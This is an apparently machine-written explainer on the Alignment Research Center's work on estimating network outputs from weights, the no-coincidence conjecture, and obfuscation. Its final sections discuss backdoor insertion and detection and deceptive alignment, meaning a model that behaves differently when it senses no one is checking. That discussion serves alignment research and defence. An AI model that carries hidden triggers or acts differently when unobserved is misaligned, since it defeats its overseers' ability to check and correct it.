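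The last term averages to zero, so the estimate for two half-spaces is $\frac14 + \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{2\pi}$. If the vectors are 60 degrees apart, then $v_1 \cdot v_2 = \frac12$ and the estimate is 0.330. The true probability is $1/3$. Multiplying in a third half-space gives

$$\frac18 + \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2 + v_1 \cdot v_3 + v_2 \cdot v_3}{4\pi}.$$

For two half-spaces, the linear method leaves out terms that depend on the cube and higher powers of the dot product. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so in 10,000 dimensions their dot product is typically about 0.01 in size, and its cube is about a millionth. But if two vectors have a dot product of 0.99, the method gives a probability of 0.408 when the true value is 0.477. The method is accurate because the vectors are random, and it could do badly on vectors that someone chose.

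ARC sets $d$ to the largest whole number for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has roughly $n^d$ coefficients, so the algorithm stores at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ numbers, which is about the number of runs sampling would use. Fitting the coefficients by ordinary regression would take about $1/\varepsilon^4$ operations per step, which is too slow. Neyman and colleagues reduced this to about $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated when the inputs are normally distributed.

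They had no general solution for vectors drawn from a normal distribution that favours some directions over others, although they believed they had solved one special case. They also had no solution for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm, and did not know whether solving that case would require an explanation.

### Random formulas and permanents

The half-space method is one case of a more general approach, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes. It applies to problems of the form

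$$M(c,x) = F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x),$$

where $F$ is a simple function and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are random. For half-spaces, $F(c_i, x)$ is 1 if $c_i \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise.

In random #3-SAT, $x$ assigns true or false to each of $n$ variables, and each $c_i$ is a random clause such as "$x_2$ or not $x_5$ or $x_9$". $F$ is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise, so the average of $M$ is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause. A clause with three different variables excludes one eighth of the assignments, so treating the $k$ clauses as independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^k$. The true fraction differs when clauses share variables. For permanents, each $c_i$ is a row of a random matrix, $x$ is a random matching of rows to columns, and $F$ is the row's entry in the column that $x$ matches to it. The average of $M$ is the permanent divided by the number of possible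 matchings.

All these algorithms are deduction-projection estimators that take one factor at a time instead of one layer. The difficulty is deciding what to discard in the projection step. Suppose $g$ is the product so far and $f$ is the product of the remaining factors. The final answer is $\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)g(x)]$, so any feature of $g$ that is unlikely to correlate with $f$ can be discarded. Identifying these features doesn't require knowing $f$, because $F$ and the distribution of the remaining $c_i$ are known. ARC treats functions as vectors and keeps the part of $g$ along the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}_f[f f^{\mathsf T}]$, which are the directions in which $f$ tends to be largest. The largest eigenvalue it leaves out determines the worst average squared error. This has worked where the problem has enough symmetry to make the eigenvectors easy to find.

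The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling for half-spaces and #3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors. Permanents give the conjecture weaker support. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues listed the permanent of a random matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s among the problems they had solved, but the 2026 post calls matching sampling on it trivial, because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated. The permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix has $n!$ terms, and guessing 0 for their average gives an expected squared error of $1/n!$. For a 20-by-20 matrix, sampling would need more than $10^{18}$ runs to do as well. Matrices of 0s and 1s are harder because terms that share entries are correlated, and ARC's algorithm for them still does worse than sampling.

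ARC has another method for #3-SAT, based on simulating random walks, that needs less randomness in the problem. It writes each factor as a weighted sum of products of input bits, where each bit is $+1$ or $-1$, and requires all but a few of the weights to be zero. The sizes of the non-zero weights can be worst-case, as long as their signs are random.

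## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

ARC's most developed example of analysis outperforming sampling is for ordinary layered networks with random weights. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. If the network is wide and has only a few layers, the algorithm needs far less arithmetic than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

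The network has $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, meaning $n$ neurons each. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by an $n \times n$ matrix of weights and applies an activation function, ReLU by default, to every result. A final matrix turns the last hidden layer into $n$ outputs. The weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard starting point for training. The input is $n$ independent standard normal numbers.

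The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. The researchers then average the algorithm's squared error over many networks. Most of the theory of wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the weights, which gives little information about any particular network.

### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, and they come in orders. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders follow from a rule: the average of a product equals a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each group contributes its own cumulant. For three variables this gives

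$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa[X,Y,Z] + \kappa[X,Y]\,\kappa[Z] + \kappa[X,Z]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[Y,Z]\,\kappa[X] + \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y]\,\kappa[Z].$$

The third-order cumulant $\kappa[X,Y,Z]$ is the part of $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ that the means and covariances don't account for. For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Z = XY$. All three means and all three covariances are 0, but $XYZ$ is always 1, so $\kappa[X,Y,Z] = 1$.

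For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0. A neuron in a wide random network adds up hundreds of small contributions, so by the central limit theorem its value before the activation function is close to normal. A few low-order cumulants therefore describe it well. Researchers have passed means and variances through networks since at least 1999, and in 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed carrying cumulants through a computation. Wu and colleagues worked out how to carry cumulants up to any order $K$ through a network, with an error that provably shrinks as the network gets wider.

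### One pass through the network

With $K = 2$, the algorithm keeps a list of means $\mu$ and a table of covariances $\Sigma$, whose diagonal holds the variances.

1. The input has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, so $\mu$ starts as a list of zeros and $\Sigma$ as the identity matrix.
2. To pass through a weight matrix $W$, the algorithm replaces $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W \Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$. This step introduces no error, whatever the distribution.
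3. To pass through the activation function, the algorithm treats each neuron as normal with the mean and variance it has tracked so far. It computes the exact mean and variance that a normal variable would have after the activation. It also multiplies the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ by $c_i c_j$, where $c_i$ is the average slope of the activation function at neuron $i$. For ReLU, this slope is the probability that the neuron is active.
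4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, the algorithm multiplies the means by the final matrix and returns the result.

The approximation in step 3 comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a weighted sum of the same Hermite polynomials that the half-space method uses: $1$, $z$, $z^2 - 1$, $z^3 - 3z$ and so on. For a standard normal $z$, cutting the sum short gives the best approximation of that degree. For ReLU the expansion begins

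$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1) + \cdots$$

With $K = 3$ the algorithm also keeps an $n \times n \times n$ table of third-order cumulants. Some of these are nonzero even when a layer's inputs are exactly normal. If neuron 1 is correlated with neuron 2, and neuron 2 with neuron 3, then the bend in neuron 2's ReLU creates a three-way relation among the three neurons' outputs. The full formula for the activation step adds up all such chains, and the algorithm drops the ones that become negligible in wide networks.

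### One ReLU layer by hand

Let $z$ be standard normal and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The mean of $h$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$. Half of the inputs become 0, so the average of $h^2$ is half the average of $z^2$, or 0.5. The variance is therefore $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$.

Now take two such neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, whose inputs have correlation $\rho$. The Hermite expansion gives their covariance as

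$$\mathrm{Cov}[h_1, h_2] = 0.25\,\rho + 0.0796\,\rho^2 + 0.0066\,\rho^4 + \cdots,$$

which is 0.145 for $\rho = 0.5$. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0, and the estimate of the next neuron's mean is 0.399 times the standard deviation of this difference.

| What the estimator tracks | Variance of $h_1 - h_2$ | Mean of the next neuron |
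|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Covariance as well | 0.391 | 0.249 |
| True value | 0.391 | 0.199 |

Including the covariance removes more than half of the error. The rest comes from $h_1 - h_2$ not being normally distributed, because it is exactly 0 whenever both neurons are off. Higher-order cumulants describe this departure from normality. The departure would matter much less in a layer of 256 neurons, because the next neuron would add up 256 terms instead of two.

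### Repeated neurons, a missing trace and large tables

In a random network of width $n$, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 at width 256. At that correlation, the first term of the covariance formula is within about 2% of the correct value. But a neuron's correlation with itself is $\rho = 1$ at any width, so the first term always gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341.

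Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately. They expand the activation function and also its square, cube and so on, which lets them compute quantities such as the average of $h^2$ directly. They call the results power cumulants. For $K = 2$, this means computing every variance exactly while still approximating the covariances between different neurons.

Another correction, used when $K$ is odd, is to track one extra number, the sum of those cumulants of order $K+1$ in which the neurons occur in pairs. For $K = 1$ this is the sum of all the variances. Without it, an algorithm that tracks only means would have to use a fixed variance for every neuron. With both corrections removed, the error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

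The tables are also large. At width $n = 256$, the third-order table has 16.8 million entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes about $n^4$ operations. The factorised version of the algorithm stores three much smaller matrices, from which it could compute any entry of the table, and multiplies those by the weights. This gives the same estimates in about $n^3$ operations. However, the matrices grow with every layer, so the number of operations rises with the square of the depth. Going by the leading terms of the researchers' operation counts for $K = 3$, factorising reduces the number of operations by a factor of five at width 256 with 4 hidden layers, but saves nothing at about 20 layers.

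### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\varepsilon)_i - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]_i\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2)$$

for every output $i$ as the width $n$ grows. The basic version runs in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, which matches sampling. If $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, the factorised version runs in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, which beats sampling by a factor of $n$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

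These running times hold because tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error of about $1/n^K$, and each extra order makes the calculation about $n$ times longer.

| Squared error | Order $K$ | Sampling | Basic version | Factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n^2$ | 2 | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^3$ |
| $1/n^3$ | 3 | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ |
| $1/n^4$ | 4 | $n^6$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ |

The theorems guarantee a smaller advantage over sampling than some of these rows show, because $K$ has to be a whole number. If the target is slightly below $1/n^3$, the algorithm needs $K = 4$. The factorised version then takes $n^4$ operations, while sampling takes only slightly more than $n^5$.

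The proofs do not cover ReLU, the activation function in the main experiments, because it is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend them. The guarantee is also only average-case, and it treats the depth as fixed, so it does not show how quickly the error grows with depth. They conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where the constant depends on $K$. Sampling does not have this problem. They leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the tolerance shrinks at a fixed width.

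### Tests on random networks

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To get reference answers, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a program performs.

At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With 8 hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. Sampling with inputs spread more evenly than chance would spread them improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10.

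The squared error fell roughly as $1/n^K$ in wide networks, as the theory predicts, and grew roughly as $L^K$ in deep ones. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. GELU and tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU.

These savings are measured in FLOPs, and the algorithms generally did worse when measured by running time. On a modern graphics processor, they still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center says that they often lose to sampling. Most of the running time went on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in unoptimised Python. The FLOP counts also leave out repeated work. For example, a table of covariances holds every value twice, and the counts assume that each value is computed only once, but the researchers did not write software that does this. They expect better code to close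 most of the gap, which seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown a hundredfold saving in running time at 4 layers.

To test estimates of rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They ran the factorised algorithm with $K = 3$, which took about as much compute as sampling with 5,695 runs. That many samples have about a 1% chance of including an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs, and if they do include one, the resulting estimate is about a hundred times too high. The algorithm's typical error for such events was under 30% of the true probability.

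Part of this advantage comes from assuming a shape for the distribution, which can also be done with samples. The researchers therefore used samples to measure the mean, variance and third-order cumulant of the last neuron's input, and calculated the probability from those. This worked better than counting events but not as well as deriving the same cumulants from the weights. The algorithm beat every alternative down to probabilities of about 1 in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing 0. The events tested were also convenient because they lie at the far end of a nearly normal distribution, whereas a hidden trigger like the one in the invoice example may not.

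The algorithm's estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them in place of a sampled loss. To test this, the researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They combined the two into one larger network and used the algorithm with $K = 2$ to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training using the same compute per step. One likely reason is that training makes the weights less random, and the method is reliable only for random weights. Another is that sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, whereas the algorithm's errors can be in the same direction at every step.

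### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now paying other people to improve on these methods, through a contest it runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC explains that its own methods break down as networks get deeper and says it is very confident somebody can do better.

Entrants submit a program that takes a random ReLU network's weights and returns each neuron's average value. The score is the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the FLOP budget the program used, with a minimum value for that fraction. Lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget, the organisers replace its answer with zeros. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their code. ARC nevertheless "strongly" expects the best possible algorithms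 to be mechanistic.

The network has changed with each round of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOP budget per network | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | 1/8 |
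| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 1/64 |

Phase 1 offered \$50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 offers \$100,000. The organisers first planned to announce the results on 1 October 2026, but Phase 2 now accepts entries until 17 October, so the contest has no final winner yet. The organisers will decide the final ranking by running each team's chosen program on new networks.

The most detailed evidence from Phase 1 favours refined sampling. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, by an entrant who goes by skibidi toilet (2026), presents this evidence, including a comparison with ARC's method at the contest's depth. The row for plain sampling below follows from that paper's variance for a single run and the budget, which allows about 65,000 runs.

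| Method, at width 256 with 32 layers | Squared error | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulants, $K = 2$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.8% |
| Cumulants, $K = 3$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 304% |
| Plain sampling | about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 100% |
| Refined sampling | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 41% |

With $K = 2$, ARC's method roughly matches sampling even at this depth, since about 620 random runs would give the same error using just under 1% of the budget. With $K = 3$, the method is more than thirty times less efficient than sampling, which could reach the same error with about 9% of the budget.

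The refined method still runs the network on tens of thousands of inputs, but chooses them carefully. The contest's networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles every neuron's value. The program can therefore account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. It uses 66,048 directions, spaced so that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5. It also calculates some averages and variances in the first two layers directly from the weights, and corrects the samples to match. The resulting estimate has about 2.5 times less squared error than plain sampling with the whole budget. Faster matrix multiplication and skipping rarely active neurons cut the computation by a similar factor.

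The program uses some analysis of the weights, but it mostly samples. According to skibidi toilet, it scored 3.7 times better than the best rival with a disclosed method, which also used sampling, and 16 times better than the best disclosed cumulant method. The same report mentions entries with undisclosed methods that scored much better on the public leaderboard, so it doesn't settle which approach won Phase 1.

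Phase 1 was also an unfavourable setting for cumulants. If the conjecture about $(L/n)^K$ is right, accuracy depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was eight times higher in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. Phase 2's ratio of 1/64 is the same as for width 256 with 4 layers, where ARC's method clearly beat sampling. But the published $K = 3$ version would probably still exceed Phase 2's budget, by a factor of almost four if its leading term is a good guide. An entrant using third-order cumulants would need a more efficient way to track them. If refined sampling also wins in Phase 2, that will be much stronger evidence against ARC's expectation than the Phase 1 result.

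### Why trained networks are harder

The algorithm can ignore high-order cumulants because, in a random network, they result from many small effects with unrelated signs. Training can align those signs. Suppose an output sums 256 hidden neurons, each weighted by $+1/16$ or $-1/16$. Each neuron applies a ReLU to a standard normal input, which gives it a third-order cumulant of 0.326. If we treat the neurons as independent, random signs give the output a third-order cumulant of about 0.0013 in magnitude. If training makes every weight positive, the cumulant is 0.020, sixteen times larger.

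This problem already arises in the two-layer case that Neyman and colleagues had only partly solved by 2025. The case is useful because all the structure is in the second layer of weights. The first layer is random, so the hidden neurons still have the statistics of a random network.

When training shapes every layer, a single high-order cumulant may determine the answer. Imagine ten neurons, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Nine are independent and the tenth is their product. Any nine of the ten are then independent, so every joint cumulant of two to nine different neurons is 0, while the joint cumulant of all ten is 1. If a later neuron computes whether the product of all ten is positive, an algorithm that stops at $K = 4$ will predict that it is positive half the time, when it always is. Raising $K$ to 10 is infeasible because a layer of 256 neurons has nearly $3 \times 10^{17}$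 sets of ten.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that an estimator could handle such cases if it received advice about which high-order cumulants to track. In this example, the advice would only need to identify the ten neurons. As in the "train and explain" version of the conjecture, another algorithm would have to update the advice during training. ARC has not found such an algorithm and expects this part to be much harder than the random case.

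The advice could describe a more structured random process that might have produced the trained weights. The estimator would then treat the weights as a typical draw from that process, much as it now treats them as independent normal numbers. A good description would also compress the weights, because it would record their pattern and leave only the random part to specify.

ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function, such as a cryptographic hash, to its weights and then use only the result. The result could have a simple pattern even if the weights looked completely random. The advice would then have to describe that pattern, which a compressed description of the weights would miss.

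## Whether explanations exist and whether they can be found

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates ARC's two main assumptions, that the behaviour of networks has explanations and that a computer can find them. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, although he admits that this is a philosophically bold belief. He is less confident in the second assumption, and puts the odds at less than 50-50 that explaining a behaviour takes not much more effort than finding the behaviour did.

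### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Christiano's confidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics and physics. Someone may expect simulated billiard balls to spread evenly over the table and find that they favour one side, or expect a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and see it succeed 99%. He claims that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough to predict the result approximately.

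The no-coincidence principle, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it, is the belief that whenever mathematics seems to contain an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates it with $\pi$. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of $\pi$ instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation that a mathematician could point out. Nobody has seen any sign of such an explanation, so mathematicians believe that the digits are evenly distributed.

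The explanation for a pattern can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

Some readers of ARC's post think the principle is false. One of them, citing Stephen Wolfram's work on simple programs, argued that most true statements have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, a short program may run for exactly 100 steps and then stop, for no deeper reason. Hilton replied that the principle isn't meant to cover such cases. About 1,000 possibilities can be described in 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be, and none needs a reason. ARC's claim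 covers only coincidences too improbable to expect by chance, given the number of places one could have looked.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises a harder case. The Hadamard conjecture is that, for every $n$ divisible by 4, an $n \times n$ table can be filled with $+1$s and $-1$s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians have built such tables for many sizes above 20 and overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, even though treating the pairs of rows as independent suggests that the tables should be practically non-existent once $n$ reaches 20. Matolcsi recalls that ARC looked for a simple argument and couldn't find one. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, which he considers an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

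### A conjecture about random circuits

The principle is too vague to test, so in 2023 ARC formulated a precise version for reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit takes three bits and permutes their eight possible settings, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. The "coincidence" is the property $P(C)$ that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

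To see how surprising this would be, treat $C$ as a random shuffle of all the strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 20$, about a million inputs should violate the property, and the chance that none does is about 1 in $10^{455{,}000}$. ARC's suggested recipe for a random circuit uses 8,000 gates at this size, which allows at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits, so chance alone should not produce even one with the property.

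Some circuits do have it. If $C$ simply reverses every bit, then an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property $P$ has some structure that accounts for it, and that a short string $\pi$, the advice, can point this structure out. Formally, the conjecture is that there is a verifier $V$ whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such that:

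- for every $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$ of polynomial length with $V(C, \pi) = 1$
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such $\pi$.

The verifier is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose $C$ leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ settings of the scrambled part end in $n$ zeros, so on average one of them gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, and the chance that none does is about 37%. An efficient verifier probably can't determine which of these circuits have the property, so it has to accept all of them. This is permissible because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

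If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. To prove that an ordinary circuit $D$ with one output bit sometimes outputs 1, it is enough to give an input for which it does. But if $D$ never outputs 1, no known kind of short certificate always proves this, and NP = coNP would mean that one exists. We can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each, changes nothing if $D(x) = 1$, and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x) = 0$. This circuit has property $P$ exactly when $D$ never outputs 1, so an infallible verifier for $P$ would provide short certificates for every such $D$. ARC also believes that NP and coNP are different. Its conjecture requires less of the verifier, which only has to detect that a circuit isn't random in some way that might give it the property.

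ARC tried simpler coincidences first. One was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier can check for this quite well without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Another was an excess of triangles in a random graph with three groups of 10,000 points, where each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability $1/100$. Such a graph should have about a million triangles, give or take 2,000, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. As ARC explains in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a verifier with short advice can recognise such graphs much faster than it could count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended this result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these problems were not rich enough to be a real test.

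### Evidence for and against the conjecture

Neyman reports that ARC looked at a random sample of small reversible circuits with property $P$, and that the structure responsible for the property was immediately obvious. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens in large circuits, where the property is too rare to find by random sampling.

The calculation above also assumes that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random shuffle. Gowers conjectured that, if the circuit is deep enough, no efficient observer can tell the two apart. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026), this conjecture is still wide open, partly because a proof would show that P ≠ NP. ARC needs only a very weak consequence of Gowers's conjecture, namely that hardly any random circuits have property $P$. If that consequence were false, Hilton thinks ARC would have to abandon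 its own conjecture.

Refuting the conjecture would be just as hard. A critic can't do it by exhibiting a family of circuits and proving that they all have property $P$, because a verifier could accept a version of that proof as the advice. Neyman points out that a critic might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without saying which one. But if NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist, so any disproof would also show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC also suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC says it would like to know if the conjecture is false, since it might then stop believing that networks are explainable and change direction, but it is unlikely to get a definite answer in time for that decision.

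Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), written by one of the sceptics, shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself in which the 99% is as close to 100% as one likes. The assumption is roughly that researchers can translate one problem into another without always producing circuits that the verifier gets wrong. In the stronger versions, the bounds on the verifier's running time and the length of the advice grow very quickly as the permitted share of errors shrinks. ARC's researchers replied that a stronger version with such bounds seemed plausible to them, so the result didn't make them less confident.

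In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson describes a version of the question about neural networks. The network takes $2n$ bits and outputs $n$ numbers. The task is to distinguish a network with random weights from one that gives at least one positive output for every input. A random network should give all-negative outputs on about $2^n$ of its inputs, so having no such inputs would again be an outrageous coincidence. Aaronson doubts that there would always be a short certificate of this property, and thinks that a network might, by default, have it for some totally inscrutable reason.

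Aaronson and a student, John Dunbar, worked out which random networks the question makes sense for in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). Many random networks give almost the same output for every input, so it would not be surprising if their outputs were always positive. Aaronson and Dunbar showed that, in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated if and only if the activation function averages 0 on normally distributed inputs. ReLU fails this test because it is never negative, but it passes if one subtracts its average of about 0.4. This makes the question well posed for networks, but nobody has answered it.

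### Obfuscation: explanations that exist but are hidden

Even if every coincidence has a short explanation, finding it might be infeasible. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named this as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. The author had some intuition for why ARC should be able to formalise explanations and check whether a particular one accounted for a behaviour, but no simple story for why finding explanations should be tractable.

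Program obfuscation is the clearest reason for doubt. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it was written without changing the function it computes. More exactly, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer who sees a rewritten version can tell which of the two it came from.

The bit-reversing circuit shows what this means for ARC. Its simple version is a row of $3n$ NOT gates. We can rewrite it by replacing a few neighbouring gates with different gates that have the same combined effect, and repeating this many times at random places. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether such small random changes could obfuscate every circuit, under an assumption that builds on Gowers's conjecture. If they can, nobody will be able to tell from the final circuit why it has property $P$.

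The circuit still has a short explanation, which is the list of changes in reverse order. A verifier could undo them one by one until it reached the row of NOT gates. So this example doesn't contradict the no-coincidence conjecture, which is only about whether an explanation exists. But an observer who has only the finished circuit can't feasibly find the explanation without a record of the changes.

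The same applies to a network's weights, since a network is also a kind of circuit. If obfuscation works as most cryptographers believe, no efficient method can explain every possible set of weights. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* said the programme sounded like a bet on P = NP, which would make any short certificate efficient to find. Christiano answered that the two aren't really related. ARC doesn't need to explain arbitrary weights, only weights produced by a training process it can watch.

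### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Researchers have argued that, for some kinds of model, an attacker could insert a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect. Aaronson notes that others have since found technical problems in an important paper on this. He adds that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. For example, a model could put a filter around itself that overwrites suspicious outputs, without first identifying the trigger.

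*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), by ARC researchers Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, connects the three subjects in its title through a simple game. An attacker hands over a model that may contain a backdoor. The defender then receives an input and has to decide whether it is the trigger.

If the trigger is rare enough, the defender can look for it by comparing the model with a copy trained on the model's answers to random inputs. Suppose that only one input in ten million activates the backdoor, and that the model is simple enough that a copy trained on 100,000 answers would agree with it on 99% of inputs. There is only a 1% chance that any of the training inputs activates the backdoor, so the copy almost certainly learns the model's normal behaviour. The defender then rejects any input on which the model and the copy disagree. If the attacker had to pick the trigger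 at random from ordinary inputs, this method catches the trigger about 99% of the time, and it also rejects about 1% of harmless inputs.

The defence requires the defender to train an accurate copy, and for sufficiently complicated programs no efficient learning algorithm can do this, assuming standard cryptography is secure. Training a copy also takes so many resources that a defender who had to do it for every model would gain little from receiving the model. The alternative is to look inside the model, but an attacker can prevent this by obfuscating it.

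Deceptive alignment resembles this game with the training process in the attacker's place. The trigger is any sign that nobody is checking, and the defender wants to know whether the model is responding to one. A defence that works against every attacker would also work against a training process that happens to produce a deceptive model. The statistical defence doesn't carry over easily, because a deceptive model's trigger probably isn't a random draw from the training inputs, and if ordinary training tends to produce deceptive models, the copy may be deceptive too.

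### Recording structure as it forms

ARC's way to avoid obfuscation is the "train and explain" approach, in which the estimator's advice grows as the model learns. ARC describes the intended result as an overseer that knows as much as the model. For example, a model might discover that a new chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, which no human knows. If the advice also contains this discovery, an estimate of the harm from the model's plans can take it into account.

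The notes have to be short, because a full record of training would be far larger than the network. Aaronson describes how Neyman turned this requirement into a question about functions in general. Let $x$ be the training data together with all the random choices, and let $f(x)$ be the trained model. Some questions about the model may be easy to answer from $x$ but infeasible to answer from $f(x)$ alone. Neyman asks whether there is always a digest of $x$ that is about as short as the model, easy to compute, and as useful as $x$ for answering such questions.

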